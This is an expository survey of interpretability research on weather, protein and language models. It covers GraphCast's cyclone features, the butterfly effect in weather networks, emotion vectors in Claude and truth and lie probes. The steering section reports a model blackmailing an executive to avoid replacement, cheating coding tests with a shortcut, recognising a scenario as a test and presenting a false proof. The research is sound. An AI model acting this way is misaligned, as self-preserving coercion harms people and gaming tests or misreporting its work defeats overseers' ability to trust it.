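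The errors on Mac1 fit this explanation. Some ligands twist part of the protein or push a loop open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of the 19 twisted structures and none of the 20 open ones, yet it placed many of these ligands well. Its confidence was only weakly related to how strongly a ligand binds. On three other proteins, docking scores were better than its confidence at separating ligands from molecules that don't bind. Boltz-2, which has a separate module for predicting binding strength, did better than AlphaFold 3 at both tasks.

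### Cyclones inside GraphCast

Weather networks start with far more physical information. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes in wind, temperature, humidity and pressure around the globe at two times six hours apart, and predicts their values six hours after the second. It repeats this step for longer forecasts. Its training data come from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

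In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. They found features for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), and daily and seasonal patterns. The best cyclone feature had an F1 score of 0.48 (1 is perfect detection), compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Other features followed the mesh of points on which GraphCast does its calculations, so they described the program rather than the weather.

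Two of GraphCast's features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not one of the model's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network inferred it, but stress that they found only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature for cold polar air at a certain time of year would track it too. Comparing years with unusually little ice to more typical years would help to distinguish these explanations.

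MacMillan and Ouellette ran a stronger test of the cyclone feature. They started a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida from 28 August 2021 and strengthened or weakened the feature by between 5% and 50% at every step. This made the hurricane correspondingly stronger or weaker, on roughly the same path. The largest increase made the storm grow without limit, which is unphysical.

They then checked whether the edited storms obeyed a force balance that holds approximately around a cyclone:

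$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the wind circling the eye, $r$ the distance from the eye, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ a number that depends on latitude and describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference. At Ida's latitude, 50 km from the eye, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a push of about 0.054 metres per second squared, and a wind of 60 metres per second requires about 0.076. So a wind 20% faster requires a pressure gradient 42% steeper. An edit that raised the wind speed and the pressure gradient by the same percentage would break the balance, but in GraphCast's forecasts wind and pressure stayed in balance for moderate edits.

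It isn't clear how much of this is due to the feature, because, as MacMillan and Ouellette note, the rest of the network may have corrected for the edit. Beylich, Tempest and Selz (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, turned the intermediate layers of GraphCast and two other networks back into weather maps. Large-scale patterns were in physical balance throughout, while small-scale ones became more balanced with each layer. The eight layers after the edit could therefore have adjusted the wind to suit the pressure. Either way, GraphCast contains accurate information about which winds and pressures occur together. This information describes possible states of the atmosphere, and a network could learn it from balanced examples without learning the forces that produce the balance.

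*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that "the cyclone feature" is also too simple a description. The study compared GraphCast's features with the position, intensity and pressure pattern of 205 cyclones and found that each property was related to several features. Across five sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, the best feature's typical F1 score for position varied from 0.35 to 0.51, and in one case a different feature matched the pressure pattern best.

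Cyclone features in different layers also match different times. In the first seven layers, the feature that best matched a cyclone's position fitted its present position better than its position six hours later, and from the eighth layer on the reverse was true. A label such as "cyclone here" should therefore specify the time. Liu and colleagues tested only whether these features correspond to cyclones, not whether GraphCast uses them.

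Cyclone features also appear in SONNY, a smaller network than GraphCast. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) found one SONNY feature for Pacific typhoons and another for European heatwaves, and editing individual features changed temperature forecasts by up to 3 degrees. The heatwave feature appeared only with a sparse autoencoder that allowed each feature its own response curve. The closest match from an ordinary sparse autoencoder was over the Middle East.

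### Tiny errors and forecasts of the past

A realistic snapshot of a storm doesn't show that a network has learned how the atmosphere changes. Meteorologists can test whether it has by using the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. Errors at small scales grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. Suppose they take a day to spread from weather patterns 500 km across to those 1,000 km across, half a day from 250 to 500 km, a quarter of a day from 125 to 250 km, and so on. However small the scale of the first error, it reaches the 1,000 km scale within two days, so making the initial measurements more precise helps less and less.

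*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that weather networks lack the butterfly effect. Tiny errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, while errors of every size grew at the same moderate rate in the networks.

The same team also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. A physics-based model can't do this in practice, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, so in reverse those differences grow extremely fast. But a network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

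Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both results to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Like the weather networks, networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well, could run backwards, and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every step behaved much more like Lorenz 96 itself. Tiny errors grew rapidly and the networks could not run backwards, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

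Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei, showed a similar trade-off. It comes in versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a ten-day forecast takes 240 steps with the one-hour version and 10 with the 24-hour version, and each step adds error. The one-hour version also produced more variation at the smallest scales than the real weather record contains, so some of the rapid error growth may not be physical.

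The Lorenz experiments are more convincing because they varied the missing variables separately from the step length. They suggest that weather networks learn a different, smoother system that includes the average effects of small motions but not the motions themselves. This may be the more accurate model of the averaged data the networks train on, and it is more useful for predicting large-scale weather.

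*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four weather networks that each produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In the atmosphere, energy passes on balance from smaller motions to larger ones. FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and GenCast had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a network with physical equations for large-scale flow, reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at intermediate scales. A network can therefore match the statistics of the atmosphere's states without reproducing the process that maintains them.

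Chen and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the networks struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three of the networks started with nearly the maximum possible spread between forecasts, so only NeuralGCM-ENS could have shown the growth, and it did not. All the forecasts also began on the same day in June 2021.

The networks may still do more than replay past weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to evidence that the networks can apply what they learned from storms in one region to similar events elsewhere, which a collection of local rules could not do. But the networks struggle with extremes that have no precedent anywhere, and physics-based models still predict record-breaking events better.

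### What the inputs contain and what they leave out

The two fields differ in which physical quantities the networks receive and which they have to infer:

| | Protein language models | Structure and co-folding networks | Weather networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | amino-acid letters | letters, often related sequences and known structures, and the ligand's formula | wind, temperature, humidity, pressure |
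| Training target | hidden letters | positions of atoms in the finished structure | the same quantities some hours later |
| Missing from the data | shapes, forces | forces, energies, the process of folding, most failures to bind | small, fast motions, and quantities such as sea ice |

A cyclone is a pattern in wind and pressure, which GraphCast receives as inputs, so it is unsurprising that cyclones can be decoded from the model. A fair baseline would apply an equally simple detector to the input maps. The sea-ice features would be more impressive if they hold up in further tests, because GraphCast must infer the ice from its effects. For proteins, contacts are the better example of something inferred, since they can't be read from any single letter of the sequence.

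The data also differ in what they show about change. Weather records show successive states of the atmosphere, so they constrain the laws by which it changes, at least at the scales they cover. Protein structures show only the end point of folding. Many different folding processes could lead to the same structures, so training a network on the structures alone can't determine which process is real.

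More complete data would therefore have different effects in the two fields. Training on records of altered binding sites and of molecules that failed to bind would favor co-folding networks that represent the attractions holding a ligand in place, and should make the networks more useful for designing drugs. In the Lorenz experiments, adding the missing motions made the networks match the physics better but forecast worse.

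## Text written by people: features for emotion and for truth

Most text is produced by a person with a body, beliefs and motives, and nobody has equations for that mechanism as physicists do for the atmosphere and for the forces inside a protein. A language model receives only the words the person wrote. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict each word from the ones before it.

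To predict text well, a language model has to represent something about the writer. Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a late parcel. An angry customer is more likely than a calm one to write "unacceptable" and less likely to write "no rush", so a model that detects the anger in the first line will predict the rest better. It doesn't need to represent the customer's pulse or stress hormones. Two customers who differ in these but would write the same words with the same probabilities are predictively equivalent.

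The emotion in a text may not be the writer's own. A cheerful novelist can write about a terrified child, and a model predicting the next sentence needs to represent the child's fear, even though nobody felt it. Similarly, the model has to predict what the writer believes, whether or not it is true. Someone who thinks a shop shuts at six will write "six" even if it shuts at five. Knowing the real closing time helps the model only because people are usually right about such things.

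### Building 171 emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion features in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They told it not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, thoughts and dialogue.

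They then passed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, mostly using a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The vector for an emotion $e$ is

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)(\bar h_e - \bar h)$$

Here $\bar h_e$ is the average activation for stories about that emotion, and $\bar h$ is the average across all the emotions. Subtracting $\bar h$ removes what the stories have in common, including their topics, because every emotion had the same 100 topics. The columns of $U$ are the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues. Multiplying by $I - UU^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, removes those directions.

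In other text, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also responded to dangers that the text didn't describe in emotional terms. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking some Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, especially just before the reply. The user expressed no terror in either version, so the vector can't be tracking only the emotion that the user expresses.

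### Steering preferences and misconduct

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by adding the vectors to its activations (steering). Before steering, they had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and used its choices to calculate a rating for each, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's rating correlated positively with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively with how strongly it activated "hostile" (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

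They also tested the vectors' effects on misconduct. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that adds up a list impossibly fast, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that works only for evenly spaced numbers. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail or cheating when the experimenters added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical size of the activations:

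| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version readily recognised the scenario as a test and so did not blackmail anyone.

Reversing the vector's sign reverses the effects, so steering does more than disrupt the model. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the effects. Steering strongly toward anger led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage for blackmail. Adding "desperate" could make the model cheat with no visible desperation in its writing, while subtracting "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters.

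### Whose emotion the vectors track

To find out how the model keeps the emotions of different speakers or characters apart, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each assigned an emotion independently of the other. They then built separate vectors for each participant's emotion on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns.

The vectors for the human's emotion on the human's turns closely resembled those for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns. Both were nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking. The same pattern appeared when the participants were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model represents "the present speaker's emotion" and "the other speaker's emotion". This coding suits its task, as "mine" and "yours" suit Othello-GPT's.

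The vectors also reflect the emotion relevant at the current point in the text. Their activity just before the assistant's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. The vectors can stop representing a character's sadness while the text is about something else and represent it again when the character returns.

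Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a feature for a lasting mood by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about other things. The probe's accuracy across 15 emotions was 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model could still represent a lasting mood in a form this method can't detect, or it may not need to store one continuously, because it can use attention to retrieve information from earlier words.

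### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves in ways modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They do not infer that the model feels anything, and they leave open whether any AI system could. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

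The neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends this usage in *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (The Transmitter) by comparing it with the word "memory". People say a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing it experiences remembering. She would still prefer a different word but thinks a better one is hard to find.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that the vectors represent concepts of emotions but don't do what emotions do. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. In their view, Claude's vectors influence its output only as any other context would. This is a fair objection to the term, since the steering experiments measured mainly what the model wrote and chose. But they go too far when they state that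 no narrowing of attention occurs. They argue that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but in a transformer the attention weights depend on the activations, so an active "afraid" vector could change which earlier words the model draws on, and researchers could measure whether it does.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a doubt that bears more directly on what the features represent. The model may represent situations, such as "an agent under pressure with few options left", and the emotion vectors may detect these because people describe such situations in emotional language. A "desperate" vector would then detect the situation rather than the emotion, just as the probe for the red die actually detected the sum of both dice.

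Peiris takes her evidence mainly from Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds the satisfaction odd because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with mistaken work, so the satisfaction is odd only if the model represented the proof as wrong.

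Sofroniew and colleagues built the vectors in a way that partly answers Peiris. They paired every topic with every emotion, so the same eviction notice appeared in stories about calm tenants and desperate ones. A vector for the premise alone would have cancelled out. But a calm tenant may also have been given savings or a friend with a spare room, in which case the situation changed along with the emotion.

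Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model concealed its actions, where sparse autoencoders had found active features for concealment and manipulation. If the emotion vectors did not activate, developers would learn that monitoring them can miss dangerous behaviour. But this test wouldn't establish what the vectors represent in the episodes where they do activate. Comparing stories with identical options and stakes, in which one character panics and the other stays calm, would be a better test of that.

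Another result suggests that these vectors at least partly represent an assessment of the situation. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, used reward and punishment to train language models in a maze with no emotional content. The punishment vector from this training aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it on unrelated tasks produced negative self-reports, refusals and excessive backtracking. A feature for "this is going badly" would explain these effects. It would also rise during failed attempts at a proof and fall once an approach seemed to work.

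### Emotion vectors in other models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built the emotion vectors the same way in a pretrained-only version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The direction along which the vectors differed most correlated with people's ratings of each emotion's valence, or pleasantness, at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce this structure, without training to act as an assistant.

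Much of the structure was already present in the vectors for individual words, before the first layer combined them. The correlation with valence was 0.48 in these vectors. The correlation with arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was only 0.18 there but 0.67 in the layer Hollowell mainly studied. So the network's layers contribute more to representing an emotion's intensity than its pleasantness. But Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as replicated, because it held only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

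van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that arousal also depends on who writes the stories. In two smaller models, the correlation with valence reached 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 and 0.41 with stories written by one of the models, but only 0.17 and 0.21 with stories written by the other. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, report a similar arrangement by valence and arousal in three more models. All of this concerns how the vectors relate to one another. It shows that the models know which emotions are alike, as a thesaurus does, and leaves open how they use that knowledge.

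Hollowell also checked which words activated each vector most. For at least 52% of the vectors, the strongest activation was on a token with no emotional meaning, such as a placeholder left by anonymisation, although the surrounding passage usually fit the vector's label. The labels are therefore more reliable for passages than for single words.

Interventions on other models have had mixed results. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found that in two small Qwen models, a probe could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time using only eight emotion scores. They then removed activity along the emotion directions. This reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing an equal amount along random directions, by an extra 2.4 percentage points in one model and 1.1 in the other. On film reviews, the extra losses were below 0.7 points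 and not statistically significant. Removing equal amounts may have left part of the emotion signal in place, so the models could depend on it more than these differences in accuracy indicate. Still, a control like this makes a large effect from steering with a vector easier to interpret.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that, in a model that produces speech, only the vector for sadness reached its target. Speech steered towards anger scored about a quarter as high as real angry speech and sounded happy more often than angry. This could happen if the anger vector mainly carried arousal, which anger and happiness share.

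*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that steering 25 models along a direction for pain had consistent effects on how they completed neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". This is good evidence that the models have a concept of pain that can affect their output, but weak evidence about whether they feel pain. A model with that concept strongly active would complete the sentence in the same way when writing a character's lines. A model's statements about itself can also come from human text, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own way of adding as the method taught in school.

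### Truth, belief and acceptance

An emotion vector may track an emotion or the situation that usually causes it. A feature that separates true statements from false ones has a similar ambiguity, because it could track what is true, what the writer believes or what most people would accept. These usually coincide, but not always:

| Statement | True | Writer believes it | Most readers would accept it |
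|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in a guidebook | yes | yes | yes |
| "Paris is in Spain", as an example of an error | no | no | no |
| "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", in an old quiz book | no | yes | yes |
| "Mercury is, on average, the planet closest to Earth", by an astronomer | yes | yes | no |
| "I posted your parcel on Monday", by a seller who forgot | no | no | yes |

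Most collections of true and false statements contain only examples like the first two. A probe trained on them could learn any of the three properties and score equally well.

Models can represent some of these differences. Zhu and others, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, decoded from a model's activations whether a character in a story held a true or false belief. Changing those activations altered the model's answers to questions about the character's beliefs. But the facts in such a story are whatever the narrator says they are, so even a feature that separates fact from a character's belief may follow the narrator's account.

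### A readout that imitates the judge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a form of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. The system's owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train a readout to answer their questions from the system's activations, using cases that people can judge from the video.

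One possible readout translates the system's own knowledge into an answer. Another works out what a person watching the video would say. They agree whenever the video isn't misleading:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Readout that reports the system's knowledge | Readout that predicts a person's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | a diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
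| A thief takes it in full view | an empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | a diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

In the third case, the system may have information about the photograph because it has to predict the video exactly, including how the picture stays the same when the light changes. That information is in the activations, but the second readout does not output it.

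More labels of the same kind don't help. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and photographs fool them in ten. A readout that reports what actually happened disagrees with ten labels, while one that predicts people's judgement matches them all, so training favours the second. If the owners added a second camera, a readout could still learn to predict the judgement of people who see both views, and the problem would return with any trick that fooled both cameras.

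Christiano and his co-authors considered many ways of favouring the honest readout and looked for a case in which each would fail. Preferring the simpler readout, for instance, could fail if the system's internal model differs greatly from human concepts, because translating it may then be more complicated than predicting what people would say. This worry seems particularly relevant to language models, which are pretrained to predict what people say. But it is a worry about the worst case, and the report didn't show that ordinary training leads to an imitator.

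### The first truth probes

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and looked for a direction in the activations that gives each statement a probability $p$ and minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) - \big(1 - p(x^-)\big)\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

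The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one statement is true. The second rules out answering 0.5 every time. Truth meets both conditions, but so does any other property that one statement of each pair has and the other lacks. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed this in 2023 by adding the opinion of a character called Alice to the texts. The method then often found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

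In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went back to labelled statements, using simple sentences about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers to look for truth directions in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers was almost perfect on Spanish translations, so it can't have relied on facts about numbers. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did much worse, which suggests that the direction isn't just a measure of how probable a sentence is. When Marks and Tegmark moved the activations for a false statement along the direction, the model tended to treat the statement as true.

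This was strong evidence that the model uses a general feature, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that the feature might not represent truth. All their statements were uncontroversial, so they couldn't tell whether it represented what is true or what is commonly believed.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had made this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which examined two earlier kinds of probe, including the one by Burns and colleagues. They found that probes trained on plain statements often failed on the same statements with a "not" added. A feature for truth should reverse when a statement is negated, so these probes had learned something else. They also argued that even a probe that handled negation might be tracking what people commonly believe rather than what is true. They left open whether language models have beliefs. In their view, tracking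 the truth can be useful to a system even if its training only rewards predicting words, and whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They reported that the models they studied have one direction that separates true from false in all statements and another that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on plain statements picks up a mixture of the two, but adding negated statements to its training lets it isolate the first. This answers the empirical half of the objection. The first direction could still track common belief instead of truth, because negating a commonly believed statement also produces a commonly disbelieved one.

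### Whether truth probes generalise

Later work gives a reason to expect such a feature in a text predictor. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised the individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. Predicting real text would similarly favour a feature for how reliable a source is. But a source can also be consistently wrong. To predict a book of popular myths, a model needs information about which myths people believe, which a feature for accuracy alone would not supply.

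How well truth probes generalise depends heavily on what the test changes. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues changed only the wording of statements, using typos and rephrasings that kept the meaning the same. The further the wording moved from typical training text, the less clearly the models' activations separated true statements from false ones. A typo doesn't affect whether a statement is true, so these probes depend partly on how familiar the text looks.

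Other researchers use similar probes to detect when a model is lying. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using simple facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested it on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. However, a transcript about concealing a crime differs from ordinary chat in many ways, so a feature that detects talk of wrongdoing would also do well on this test.

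*Liars' Bench*, released later that year, tested existing detection methods more broadly, on more than 70,000 honest and dishonest replies from four models. The methods systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. These cases matter most, because a reader can catch many of the others without a probe.

Lie detection also requires a different label from truth, because a model that repeats a myth it has learned is wrong but isn't lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which trains probes on replies from *Liars' Bench*, counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition is sensible, but because it relies on the model's other answers, it can't identify a falsehood that the model tells consistently.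 If a model always gave the answer people expect, even when its activations supported a different one, its replies would not reveal the difference, as with the imitating readout in the vault.

A feature that seems to represent correctness can easily turn out to track something related, as a direction in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) shows. The researchers had a model play a game in which it guessed a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. They found the direction by comparing Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point in a paragraph where the rule was satisfied. The direction also worked outside the game. On mathematics problems, activation along it was higher when the model later described its answer as correct, and pushing the activations along it made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack. On 225 programming problems, activation along it tended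 to be higher for correct code than for corrupted versions.

But one of the corruptions only replaced variable names with single letters, which makes code harder to read but not wrong. The direction separated these versions from the originals more clearly than it separated buggy code from the originals. Its value also depended on what training had rewarded. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and the value then tended to rise on that word. When these models had to use their preferred word to name things in a program, they wrote fewer comments, as they did when the experimenters pushed them towards confidence. The feature therefore seems to track how well things appear to be going by the standards the model has learned. Comparing working code that has unhelpful names with broken code that has clear names would show how far those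 standards differ from correctness.

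## Same output, different features: does performance fix what is inside?

The clock and pizza networks computed the same sums by different procedures, though both placed the numbers on circles. Networks with the same output can have much less in common. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw almost identical pictures of a skull but have very different features.

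### Two networks that draw one skull

Each network draws a picture one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs a colour. Each unit inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so a researcher can view every unit's activity as a picture.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, each generated by its own small network, and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then made random changes to the parents' weights, and sometimes added units or connections, to produce the next 15. Users could continue from pictures that others had published, and they often had no target in mind. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical early, then resembled a face, and only later a skull.

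Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to lower the loss. They first converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, then replaced its weights with random numbers. They trained this network for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in the skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, many units show irregular patches that look nothing like a skull, and the two halves don't match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call features "fractured" when a network stores the same information several times instead of reusing it, and "entangled" when it mixes things that should be separate. They call the evolved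 network's features "unified" and "factored".

They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth without changing the rest of the skull, and another closed one eye. In an evolved network that draws an apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorted the picture rather than changing a recognisable part of it. The paper shows only selected examples, but Kumar and colleagues published the full set.

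Because features needn't line up with single units or weights, Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network was orderly along other directions. They plotted the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways.

### What one picture can and cannot determine

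The evolved network produced the colours that the other network trained on, so we know the generating mechanism exactly. The trained network matched the evolved network's output almost perfectly on every training input without reproducing its parts. This one case is enough to prove that good performance on a training task does not determine a network's features.

The trained network differs from the evolved one in two ways, with different causes. Symmetry is visible in the picture, so the trained network failed to use a regularity in its data. But nothing in a single picture shows that the mouth can open while the eyes stay still. A skull with a movable mouth and one without are predictively equivalent for that picture, like the two mess3 machines. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) treats fractured features as a case of this gap, where interventions can distinguish mechanisms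 that observed data cannot.

The evolved network probably has a movable mouth partly because Picbreeder's users chose among randomly altered copies, generation after generation. Networks that random changes tended to ruin would have left fewer descendants. The difference between the evolved and trained networks is still real, but varying one weight favours the evolved network because its ancestors had survived that kind of change, which the trained network never faced.

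The experiment does not show what happens in large models, which train on vast numbers of varied examples instead of one picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on. At some point the network might begin to use a single representation of symmetry for all the skulls, or it might only accumulate more fragments.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right. They point out that the improvement could come from a unified procedure or from fragments that cover more cases. GPT-3's error is also ambiguous, because the model might have misread the list of animals and then added with the same circuit it used for pencils.

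They also cite Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture. This seems doubtful, because Claude used the same last-digit feature for written sums and for the years of journal volumes. The trained skull network lacks this kind of reuse.

Interventions can test for reuse more directly. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) examines whether a network has one representation of a function that appears in several languages, or a separate one for each language. It reports causal reuse in language models and explains why some kinds of training data favour a single representation. It also notes that a failed intervention rules out a reusable representation only at the place tested.

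### Can gradient descent find the orderly solution?

Two replies suggest that gradient descent doesn't have to cause fracture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset the other weights and trained it again. With suitable settings, some of its features became symmetrical. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features.

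To measure the effect, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. No weight passed this test after they used any of three standard methods for removing weights. With their own method, up to 18% of weights passed, and the original Picbreeder skull appears to score 63%. The share that passed also depended on the number of layers and peaked at a different depth for each picture. But a weight that barely affects the picture would also pass, so the score measures robustness as much as separate control of the picture's parts.

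Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up that includes two of the original authors, changed the loss instead:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added penalty. The penalty, $L_{\text{aux}}$, is the error of a small second network that compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. The main network can lower this penalty only by making its activations more regular. When Sheppard and colleagues trained networks this way on a Picbreeder butterfly, some developed much more symmetrical features, though the result depended on the random starting weights.

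The penalty also helped with arithmetic. The researchers trained transformers on half of all division problems modulo 97 and counted the steps until the networks solved at least 99% of the other half. The best version of the penalty reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 8,000 when training also used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, it reduced the median from 1,255,000 to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never reached 99%.

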